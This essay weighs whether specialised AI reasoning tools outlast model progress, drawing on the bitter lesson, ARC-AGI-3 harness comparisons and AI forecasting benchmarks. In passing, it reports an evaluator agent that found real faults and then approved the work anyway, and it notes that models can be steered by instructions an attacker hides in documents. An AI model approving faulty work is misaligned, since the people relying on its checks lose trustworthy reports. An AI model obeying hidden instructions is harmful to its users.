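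Abram Demski had already defended work of this kind in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), while conceding that it would probably accelerate capabilities. By "slop" he means output that looks right and isn't. He fears that researchers will one day ask an AI how to make its successors safe, receive a convincing but mistaken answer, and act on it. He therefore wants AI that knows the limits of its knowledge and draws the conclusions its reasons support. Steve Byrnes replied that an AI that produces slop is an AI that doesn't work very well, so fixing it means building a more powerful one. If the helpful and dangerous abilities are the same, getting them a day sooner gains nothing. He added that safety researchers who only wanted better AI assistance could do nothing for six months and have it anyway.

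Demski answers in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* that developers can quickly test whether a change makes an AI system stronger today, but not what the change will lead to in the long run. An AI might therefore be good at strengthening AI systems while giving bad advice about their eventual safety. As with Finnveden's similar contrast between building and understanding, it is uncertain whether the two kinds of ability are separable. If they are, developers can improve advice on hard-to-check questions without adding as much to dangerous capabilities; otherwise, Byrnes is right. Demski's evidence came largely from faulty mathematical proofs by models of early 2025 and earlier, so it only weakly supports a claim about later systems.

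Wei Dai, who has long argued that AI safety depends on progress in philosophy, raised a more specific version of the problem in response to the hope that well-reasoning AI advisers would recognise runaway AI self-improvement as dangerous and warn people against it. He observed that current AI systems learn much less from each example than people do and compensate with enormous quantities of data. This works for games, mathematics and coding, where data or feedback is plentiful, but works poorly for philosophy and long-term strategy. If good judgment in those fields requires AI to learn as efficiently as humans, then whoever achieves that efficiency will have made AI much more capable at everything, possibly before anyone has made it safe.

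The proposal's main author accepted that better judgment would not arrive ahead of other abilities by default, and named three ways to get it. Developers could make AI learn more efficiently, which is the option Dai feared. They could invest heavily in data and feedback on questions without clear answers. Or they could build elaborate scaffolding to get better reasoning from existing models, which the author thought less likely to improve the models themselves. The reply doesn't show that either of the last two options would be enough.

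It also creates a difficulty for Finnveden's approach. Scaffolding carries less of the risk Dai described, but it is the most likely to become obsolete when the next model arrives. A general method for learning from scarce evidence would last far longer but carry the greatest risk. Expert judgments may avoid both extremes, depending on what the experts judge. A model could learn a good deal about designing its successor from 6,000 graded proposals for AI experiments, even if the graders were safety researchers, but it would learn little about that from as many memos on bank regulation.

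## Does more computing power make specialised tools obsolete?

The belief that scaffolding will soon become useless owes much to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton (2019), who helped found reinforcement learning. Sutton looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. He attributes this to the exponentially falling price of computing. Researchers tend to plan as though their computing power will stay the same. If that were true, adding their own knowledge of the problem would be one of the few ways to improve results. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, vastly more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it do better.

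Sutton thinks human knowledge and computation can be compatible, but that they conflict in practice because researchers have limited time to divide between them and become attached to their approach. Built-in knowledge also tends to complicate a program, which makes it harder to run on a larger scale.

### Chess, Go, speech and vision

The chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible sequences of moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture human understanding of the game, and they dismissed the winning method as brute force. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge of the game to avoid search, but programs succeeded by searching on a large scale and playing themselves to learn which positions tend to win.

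In the 1970s, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some programs used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, while others used statistical methods that did much more computation. The statistical methods won, and deep learning later used even more computation and less built-in knowledge. Early computer vision researchers wrote programs that looked for edges or simple solid shapes. Researchers later dropped these methods for modern neural networks, which have little built in beyond convolution, the application of the same small filter across the whole image.

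Sutton finds one pattern in these histories. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, which always helps in the short term and which they enjoy. Later, progress levels off and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way. Finally, a breakthrough comes from people who scaled up search and learning instead. The history of open-deep-research fits the pattern, since the parallel writing that made its first version possible later made its reports worse.

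Two details of Sutton's essay weaken it as a case against reasoning tools. Convolution is a human idea about images, so even the winning methods contained some human insight. Sutton also concedes that built-in knowledge helps for a while, which may be enough for an official who has three weeks.

### Whose knowledge?

People have read the essay in at least two ways, which Rogers (2026) calls "hard" and "soft" in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a post for the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. The hard reading is that scale is all you need, and the soft reading is that approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation. Rogers doubts that many language researchers seriously hold the hard view, because large models still have faults that nobody knows how to fix. For example, they state falsehoods, and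 they can't reliably tell their user's instructions from those an attacker has hidden in a document.

She then asks whether language models support even the soft reading. Her answer depends on whose knowledge Sutton meant, and he was writing about knowledge that researchers put into their programs. The developers of a language model may put in little of their own, but they train it on text written by millions of other people. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs, choose which positions to practise and get equally good information from each. A language model needs text that someone has written, and the quality of that text depends on the author's reasons for writing. Rogers adds that using text written by a model doesn't remove the dependence on people, because that model learned from people too.

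Sutton has had similar doubts. In a podcast interview that Rogers quotes, he said it was an interesting question whether language models are an example of his lesson, since they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He wondered whether systems that learn from experience would eventually replace them. Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, replies that imitating people saves computation, because learning everything from scratch would probably take an enormous amount of it.

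Rogers offers a conceptual argument and no experiment. The argument is stronger for the ministry than for mathematics and programming, where a model can practise on problems with automatic checks, much as a Go program does. Rogers points out that more text covers the common patterns in language well, but there are always more rare ones, and developers can't tell which of those they have missed. The official's problem is rare because hardly any finance ministry has had to respond to a model like Mythos, so people have written little that a larger model could learn from.

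### The case against tools, step by step

The bitter lesson suggests an argument against building specialised reasoning tools. According to this argument, a tool for forecasting or policy analysis works because its makers have built their knowledge of good reasoning into it. General methods will overtake any such tool once there is enough computing power, and this will happen before the tool has been useful enough to justify the work of building it, so its makers should do something else.

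The opening claim is true of only some parts of a tool. A prompt that tells a model to start from how often similar events have happened contains a theory of how to forecast well, but a file of old forecasts and their outcomes doesn't, and neither does permission to read a ministry's records.

The claim that general methods will outperform specialised ones is well supported where a program can easily check whether it has succeeded, as in chess. Search and learning both need such a signal. In forecasting, that signal comes slowly, because more computing power doesn't make new outcomes arrive sooner, and in strategic advice it may never come. The soft reading is therefore a good guide to forecasting, where outcomes eventually accumulate, but a poor guide to advice on unprecedented decisions.

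Sutton's essay gives little help with timing. The breakthrough in Go came two decades after the one in chess in 1997. The pace also depends on money. An essay on the economics site Econlib compares current spending on AI to the Manhattan Project and argues that progress would be slower without that spending. Companies are still spending heavily, so a short wait is the better guess for 2026, but that guess depends on their investment plans.

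The conclusion also goes further than the lesson supports, because the lesson is advice about *what* to build. Finnveden uses it this way in the durability tests, to choose between projects rather than reject them all.

### Which parts of a tool are exposed

Part of a specialised tool is more exposed to obsolescence if a better model could do its job alone. The table rates this exposure for each part of a forecasting tool that the ministry might commission. The ratings are rough judgments.

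| Part | Example | What could make it unnecessary | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reasoning steps | Find a past frequency, list reasons on each side, then adjust | A model that picks a suitable method for each question | High |
| Hand-written prompts | An instruction to give a number instead of "quite likely" | A model that gives numbers without the instruction | High |
| Retrieval | A program that finds and ranks news reports | Better search in general assistants | Medium |
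| Tool access | A connection to statistical software | Standard connections from the model's maker | Medium |
| Data | Past forecasts with their outcomes | Models that need fewer examples, or another source of them | Low |
| Evaluations | Scored questions about AI releases | Models that answer them all correctly | Low |
| Access to records | Permission to read confidential bank reports | Nothing in the model itself | Low |
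| User trust | Two years of published scores | A rival with a better record | Low |

AI companies already sell replacements for much of the upper half. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a presenter from Anthropic described a service for people who build agents. Customers control their product, task and the information they supply, while Anthropic provides the model, the software that runs it, a protected environment for executing code, password management and hosting. The talk was a sales pitch, but the division of labour it described resembles the one in the table.

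The low rating for evaluations is the most debatable. Peike Li argues on a personal blog that human knowledge keeps "moving upstream" as AI automates the layers below, and expects evaluation to be among the next layers automated. Individual tests certainly lose their value fast. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, the best models scored below 1% in March 2026, and one scored 99.9% in September. Questions about next year's events can't lose their value in the same way, because nobody knows the answers yet. A ministry that wants a lasting evaluation should therefore pay for a steady supply of new questions rather than a fixed set.

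### Scaffolding that became dead weight

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes scaffolding that outlived its purpose. The company's engineers noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended long tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could handle at once, a habit they called "context anxiety". Summarising the earlier conversation to make room, or compaction, did not fix this. They then wrote software that cleared all the model's working text and started a fresh agent with a written handover from the old one. These context resets solved the problem but made each run slower, more expensive and more complicated. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have the habit, so the resets became "dead weight" when the engineers used the same software with it.

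An engineer at Anthropic described simplifying the scaffolding for a project in which agents built whole applications. The scaffolding had divided the work into "sprints", each devoted to one feature. With Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the sprints, and the coding agent still worked coherently for more than two hours. On the first attempt at simplifying, the engineer had cut a lot at once and couldn't match the original performance or tell which parts had mattered. After that, the engineer took out one part at a time.

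Two parts remained. One was an agent that expanded a short request into a full plan, without which the finished applications had fewer features. The other was an evaluator, a separate agent that tried out the application and reported faults. With Opus 4.6, the evaluator was a waste of money on easier tasks, but when the agents built a music program, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record anything. At first the evaluator would identify a real fault and then approve the work anyway, so the engineer had to adjust it several times to get useful criticism.

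So software that prescribed how to work became useless sooner than software that checked the result, which fits the table. But this is one engineer's account of a handful of programming runs with the company's own models. The engineer concluded that better models shift the room for useful scaffolding to harder tasks rather than reduce it.

Anthropic responded to the dead weight by making scaffolding easy to replace. The service it built afterwards keeps a permanent record of everything an agent has done, and stores it outside the software that directs the agent, so engineers can discard that software and keep the record. The makers of a forecasting tool could do the same by storing its questions, sources and scores separately from its prompts.

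### One model, two scores

The best recent evidence on whether a very strong model still needs scaffolding comes from ARC-AGI-3, where researchers ran the same model inside different software. In the test, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a few possible actions, with no instructions or stated goal, and must work out the rules by trying things. The score rewards efficiency. If a person finishes a level in 10 actions and a model takes 100, the model's efficiency is 0.1, and the scoring rule squares this to give it 1% of the credit. Later levels count for more than early ones.

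In September 2026, ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, its report on how OpenAI's new model performed on private games. ARC Prize tested the model with two harnesses, the engineering term for this kind of scaffolding, and varied the reasoning effort, or how much the model computes before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
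| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The widely repeated comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses the best result from each column, but those results came from different levels of effort. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum to about 80 at low. ARC Prize doesn't average repeated runs, so differences of a point or two mean little. The dip at low effort in the Standard harness may be partly due to chance, but the gap between the columns is too large for chance to plausibly explain.

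The harnesses differed in what Astra could remember between turns. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, gave Astra all the information it needed to solve each game but didn't preserve its hidden reasoning, so Astra had to rely on the visible notes it chose to write for later turns. The Provider Adapter used OpenAI's own features to preserve the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to compact long conversations.

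OpenAI had described the same problem two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that the official harness of the time discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the conversation instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize itself published the even larger effect for Astra and now reports both kinds of score.

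These results count heavily against the hard reading of Sutton. In the Standard harness, raising the reasoning effort from none to maximum gained 27.5 points, while switching to the Provider Adapter with the effort still at none gained 61.5. Extra computation did not make up for the missing memory, and Astra used 49% fewer tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) with the Provider Adapter on the games it solved under both conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out the same pattern. The results are still consistent with the soft reading, because retained reasoning and compaction are general methods of the sort Sutton recommends. They contain no knowledge of the games and let a model build on computation it has already done.

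These results also came from the model's maker. Outsiders can't see Astra's hidden reasoning, so they depend on OpenAI to preserve it. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in its programming product, Codex, so a ministry using those products would get them by default. This is good evidence for the redundancy objection, but other software may not preserve the reasoning. OpenAI mentions an earlier case in which outside testers got surprisingly low scores because their software dropped it. A contractor who built the ministry's tool on an old interface could make the same mistake, and the ministry might blame the model.

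It is uncertain how much of this carries over to reasoning tools. ARC Prize stresses that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems. *Harness-Bench* (2026), from researchers at Peking University and the company Qiyuan Tech, compares seven harnesses across ten models on more ordinary work tasks. The share of tasks on which one model, GLM-5.3, earned full credit varied by 13.5 percentage points depending on the harness. That is much less than Astra's gap but enough to matter to a user. No harness was best for all ten models, so a ministry that changes its model may have to change its harness too. Forecasting offers better measurements of the effect on judgment.

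### Where the makers get their scaffolding

Some of what model makers supply began as scaffolding built by others. The ARC Prize Foundation gives the example of chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Outside researchers first added it to OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI then developed the idea internally and eventually sold it as part of its o1 model. The foundation expects the best and most general ideas to keep moving into models. A supporter of the redundancy objection would count o1 as general progress, but o1 depended partly on scaffolding that it then made unnecessary. Obsolete scaffolding can therefore have done some lasting good, if the idea behind it was general enough for a model maker to adopt.

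Ideas made for particular tasks seldom work on others. In early tests, the foundation had researchers develop harnesses with three public games in mind, then tried the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model still scored 0% on another game.

Developers outside the companies that make the models can still do very well with general-purpose tools. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5 running in its openly published software, which let the model search a log of past moves and write its own programs. Opus 5's official score was 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Strands Agents presents the two scores together, but they aren't comparable, because its own is a self-reported result on 25 games,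 while the official score comes from games that are not public. The result still suggests that outside developers can build effective scaffolding.

Models may soon build specialised tools themselves, without help from their makers or outsiders. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards and patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols' movements. If a model can do the same for bank regulation, that would greatly strengthen the premise that automated programming will make missing tools cheap.

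Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested that ability more strictly. They had nine combinations of model and reasoning effort each build a complete harness for ARC-AGI-3 three times, with no human edits. Each of the 27 harnesses then played five games, and the model that had built it received the records and could revise the whole program twice. The researchers tested every version on 20 other games not used for the revisions.

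The harnesses ranged from useless to nearly perfect. Revision helped less than it seemed to. After two rounds, the average score rose by 8.4 points on the five practice games but by only 2.8 on the other 20 (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4). Twelve of the 27 harnesses got worse on those 20 games. The models could have kept an existing version but never did.

Lehmann and Vahdati found afterwards that choosing whichever of the three versions scored highest on the practice games would have raised the average gain on the other games to 4.5 points. Much more improvement was possible, since harnesses that people helped to design have scored 100 on the public games with some current models. The models made only two revisions, and later models may make better use of them. But the models were already much better at writing new scaffolding than at recognising when the old version was better. A ministry that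 let a model rebuild its forecasting tool every few months would need its own set of scored questions, which the model could not access, to decide which version to use.

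## Forecasting as the best-measured test

Forecasting is the best place to compare general progress with deliberate tool-building, because events eventually settle the questions and developers have little influence over them. Two public tests now compare AI systems with skilled people on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. In 2026, AI forecasters roughly caught up with strong human forecasters over short periods, and builders of forecasting tools contributed a good part of the gain.

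### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench, the more contested of the two tests, is the subject of the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 post *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Each round contains 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates by filling in templates with public data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting platforms and from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Entrants to the main leaderboard may use search tools, extra training or several models at once.

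Entrants answer different sets of questions, some harder than others, so comparing raw Brier scores would be misleading. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) used the benchmark's public code to trace how the institute corrects for this. On a market question, the software subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. Suppose the price is 0.8 and the event happens. The market's error is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and someone who said 0.9 has an error of 0.01, which gives an adjusted score of −0.03. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market, and a forecaster who always matches the market scores zero. Dataset questions have no price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how other forecasters did.

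The institute then converts the results to a Brier Index, on which always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The overall score is the unweighted average of the two halves.

The human baseline dates from 21 July 2024, when 39 superforecasters each made their forecasts once. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved.

### The July 2026 finding

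By July 2026 several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from those superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information on each, gives the material to several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute gave it a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had a p-value of 0.14.

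A high p-value may mean only that there are too few questions to tell two forecasters apart, so it doesn't prove that they are equally good. The intervals Dominus calculated for the market questions in August are wide. Cassi's system had an adjusted score of −0.0220 (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055), and the superforecasters had −0.0173 (−0.0354 to −0.0016). The gap between the scores is about a seventh of the width of either interval. The institute itself cautions that the results fit parity better than AI superiority.

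Even so, this was the first time any AI system had ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. AI systems had already caught up with them on dataset questions in May. The institute finds this less surprising because dataset questions mostly require looking up past figures and working out how often something happens. Market questions more often concern one-off events.

### Good Judgment's objections

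Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, replied within days. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that AI developers keep improving their systems while the human score still dates from 2024. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas research on forecasting tournaments shows that teams do better than individuals. These objections are strong against the claim that AI now matches the best human forecasting. They are much weaker against the claim that AI matches what very good forecasters did alone in 2024, which would already be useful to a ministry that has no such forecasters.

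People have also gained better tools since 2024. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs the other main test, cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy by 24–28%. A new human baseline might therefore be higher partly because the forecasters would be using AI. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

The humans and the AI systems also answered different questions, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment and is not a direct contest, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out in April 2026. Dominus checked whether the humans had more or fewer questions with market odds already close to 0 or 100%. Correcting for the difference moved the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006. But that check can't detect every difference between the two sets. For example, developers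 now know where the dataset questions come from and can train for them, while the superforecasters in 2024 couldn't prepare this way.

Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions test much judgment about novel events. Two of the institute's examples were whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports databases and climate records provide much of the information needed to answer both.

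Changes in the published index can be misleading. In April, the superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, they scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6. The superforecasters' forecasts had not changed. Their score fell because the index includes a term for the average difficulty of all the market questions, which had risen. The change in rank was real, but the drop of nearly five points doesn't show that the superforecasters got worse.

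### Few entrants beat the market price

On market questions, an entrant can get a good score by repeating the price it was shown. The institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices, and that the model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. The superforecasters saw and used the same prices, so the prices didn't give AI an unfair advantage. But a high score on these questions doesn't show how well a forecaster would do without a market to consult.

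Dominus tested 527 entries that each had at least 50 resolved market questions. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 scored worse than the market and none scored better. Without the correction, two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, appeared to beat the market. About 90 entries had results compatible with no edge over the market, and if none of them had one, about two would still appear to beat it by luck.

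Dominus nevertheless takes those two results (uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017) seriously because other people had singled out both before the analysis. This reason is stronger for the superforecasters than for Cassi's system. The institute had singled out Cassi's system because it topped the leaderboard, but that ranking was based mostly on forecasts that Dominus then tested again, so luck could have helped it both times.

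The headline also slightly overstates the failure. The scoring uses the market price on the day forecasts are due, but entrants saw a price that was ten days older and somewhat less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 instead of 0.077. A fairer baseline is 70.9 index points, the score an entrant would get by copying the older price. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 (about three-quarters) still did no better than that.

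The institute also runs plain models, which have no access to news, on the same questions with and without the market price. They scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%. If the ministry official asks about a rival AI release that no market covers, a plain model may be almost no help to her. Her assistant can probably search, however, and the other test gives better evidence of how much searching helps.

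### FutureEval and its score

Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval in February, a new name and home for tournaments it had run since 2024. Its staff write the questions, which can ask for a yes-or-no probability, a choice among several outcomes or a number. The spring 2026 questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. That season's tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects from its best human forecasters, answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots.

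To compare the best of each side, Metaculus forms a team of ten bots and a team of the ten Pros. It picks the bots by their results on questions the Pros don't answer, so that a bot can't be selected because of luck on the shared questions. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. If the bots said 60%, the Pros said 70% and the event happened, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or about −15. If it did not happen, the bots had given that outcome 40% and the Pros 30%, so the bots score about +29. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. Only the forecasts in place at one set time count, so teams gain nothing by updating often.

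| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

A score of −20 means, roughly, that where the Pros gave the actual outcome 70%, the bots gave it 57%. At −1.25 the bots gave it 69%. (Numeric questions use a different scale, so the conversion is only approximate.)

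*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports the summer result. The p-value is 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 93.5% of the time. The interval in the table is calculated from that p-value and is consistent with a real lead of several points for either side.

The bots' progress was uneven. Through the middle of 2025, they did not gain on the Pros even as the underlying models improved, and Metaculus saw no clear trend. The gap then almost closed between mid-2025 and early 2026, a period in which the bots were not compared with the Pros. The change between spring and summer was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.784).

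Individual Pros still did very well. In spring, nine of the ten beat every individual bot. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. Combining the bots' forecasts helped only when the bots were good. According to Wilson, all 274 of the summer's bots combined scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the best ten. A ministry that averaged the forecasts of every bot it could find would lose most of the recent progress.

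These results are stronger evidence than most earlier claims of parity, which depended on past-casting, or testing forecasters on questions that had already resolved. AIA Forecaster, for instance, had a Brier score of 0.108 on such questions, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. Its makers acknowledged that a small share of its search results contained information from after the forecast date. Metaculus considered this study the best of its kind but still not conclusive.

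### The summer 2026 Metaculus Cup

Bots had a more striking success in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI won it for the first time in September 2026. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

A bot called laertes won, and the London start-up Mantic came second, ahead of more than 600 people. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) includes an example from the company's chief executive, who had reason to choose a successful forecast. Early in the contest, Mantic gave Abelardo De La Espriella about a 40% chance of winning Colombia's presidential election, when the consensus was about 30%, and he won. That forecast would earn about 29 points on the head-to-head scale.

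Although bots beat everyone in the Cup, four Pros beat every bot in FutureEval that same summer. The contests had different questions and entrants, and the order of finish over one season depends a good deal on luck. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compared results of this kind to exhibition matches. He still took them as a sign that AI forecasters had come close to human performance, which he had not believed a year earlier.

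The Cup also shows how much the choice of bot matters. In spring 2026, a simple bot that Metaculus ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants. Many of them made only a few forecasts, though, and the bot was also 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Preseen's specialised system came third in the same contest.

### Better models or better tools?

Metaculus's simple bots use different models but almost the same software, so their results can help separate the contribution of models from that of scaffolding. Each bot receives a summary of recent news and a prompt with instructions to write a few lines on how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and what could lead to a no or a yes. The bot then gives a probability. It does this five times and combines the answers.

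At first, the latest model with a short prompt could compete with almost anyone. According to Metaculus, a simple bot on GPT-4o came fourth in the third quarter of 2024, and one on o1-preview came sixth in the next quarter. One on o1 came first in early 2025, and one on o3 came second the following quarter. A person who had spent months on a forecasting tool could easily lose to such a bot, which fits the redundancy objection very well.

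The pattern changed in the autumn 2025 tournament, when the best of Metaculus's bots came tenth. In spring 2026 none reached the top ten, and only one, running on GPT-5.1, reached the top 20. Most competitors had by then learned to use the strongest models. Of 39 bot makers who answered a survey after the autumn tournament, 34 had used a frontier model. Metaculus concluded that once everyone uses frontier models, the choice of scaffolding matters much more.

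Metaculus estimated in May 2026 that good scaffolding was worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. In the autumn tournament, the top five scaffolded bots had beaten a plain bot on the same model, GPT-5, by between 5 and 11 points per question. Frontier models with the simple prompt were improving by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the scaffolded bots' lead equals about five and a half to twelve months of progress, and nine months is near the middle of that range.

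This estimate is useful but rough. Metaculus chose the five bots after seeing the results, and top finishers in a large field have usually been lucky as well as skilled, so a typical good tool probably gains less. The conversion into months also assumes that models keep improving at a constant rate. Finally, the gain depends on starting with a strong model. Metaculus' *FutureEval* newsletter stressed that no prompt could make a weaker model perform as well as a frontier model.

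An advantage "worth nine months" can last longer than nine months. If a maker can put next year's model into the same software and gain a similar number of points, the tool stays ahead. The simple bots have fallen in rank, which suggests that something like this has happened, although more and better competitors may explain part of the fall. Forecasting therefore seems to support the third premise of the redundancy objection less than the history of open-deep-research did.

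The difference may lie in what the successful makers added. In the survey, prize winners made about 28 model calls per question, against 7 for the others. They used more research sources on average, and 86% combined several forecasts. These are mostly ways of using more computation, which fits Sutton's lesson. But winners who carefully worked out how often similar events had happened also tended to do better, and that method comes from human advice about forecasting. The survey can't show which of these habits caused the success.

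Some apparent improvements fail when tested against real outcomes. Metaculus used an automatic procedure to find a prompt that would make a bot's forecasts more like those of the Metaculus human community. The new prompt did this in development, but on about 350 live questions the bot scored 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 using the old prompt. A developer who had checked the prompt only against human forecasts would have released a worse tool.

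Good scaffolding may also take little work to build. The hours makers worked barely correlated with their scores (r = 0.08), and some bots in the top ten took less than 40 hours to build. Makers who spent very little time tended not to win prizes, so some effort was necessary. A small team in a ministry could therefore build something much better than a plain assistant. These results also weaken the case for a large charitable programme to build such software, since hobbyists will probably build it anyway.

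The ForecastBench entries from xAI and Google DeepMind show that general-purpose AI developers can come close to the best specialised systems, at least when they enter a forecasting contest. Their ordinary customers may not get forecasts of the same quality.

### A forecaster trained for the job

Until recently, the most successful approach combined an off-the-shelf model with research gathered specifically for the forecast, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. Mantic has since trained a model to do both the research and the forecasting.

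Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (24 November 2026) describes how Mantic trained a forecasting model. Mantic started with Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and used another AI system to write 45,000 practice questions from the news. The model learned by past-casting, in which it searched dated archives, wrote its own code and submitted a range of likely values for each question. One question was how many vessels Japan's foreign ministry would report as remaining in the Persian Gulf by the end of June.

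Individual outcomes were a poor training signal for the model. In Mantic's simulation, an overconfident forecaster beat a sensible one 60% of the time but did much worse on average. Mantic therefore also rewarded the model for agreeing with a combined forecast from several frontier models. The specialised tool depended on general AI progress for both its starting model and part of its training signal.

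Mantic tested the trained model on 200 numerical questions held out of its training. The model was roughly as accurate as the frontier model Fable 5.2 on its medium setting, at one-fifteenth of the cost per forecast. This is the company's own test, published with a partner that sells the training service and has invested in Mantic. It covers only questions with numerical answers, and a higher setting might have made Fable 5.2 more accurate.

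Even at face value, the result is more about price than accuracy. It would help the official if she wanted to update forecasts on 5,000 questions every morning, but it doesn't give her a better answer to her one question about a rival release, for which she could easily afford the frontier model. General models tend to get cheaper, so Mantic's cost advantage might not last long, though a ministry that needs thousands of forecasts during a crisis can't wait for prices to fall.

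### What short-range accuracy leaves open

Nearly all this evidence concerns events a few weeks or months away. ForecastBench includes questions that run for up to ten years, but Good Judgment noted that few of its questions had resolved and that most of those were short-term. The spring FutureEval questions all resolved by May 2026. About half of ForecastBench's market questions also had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so their answers were already fairly clear.

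Skilled human forecasters keep their advantage on longer-term questions. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. It is reasonable to hope that AI systems good at short-term questions will also do better than most people at longer-term ones, but nobody can yet confirm this on live questions. A test of five-year forecasts made in 2026 will not finish until 2031, when nobody will be using the same models. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked a system from the company FutureSearch about a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. People most want help with questions like this, but it will take years to find out how good the answer was.

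Decisions also depend on conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if somebody takes a particular step. Mantic made 100,000 of these by forecasting next year's revenue and earnings per share for every company in the S&P 500, both if each of 50 scenarios happened and if it did not. Each scenario will either happen or not, so at least half of these forecasts can never be scored.

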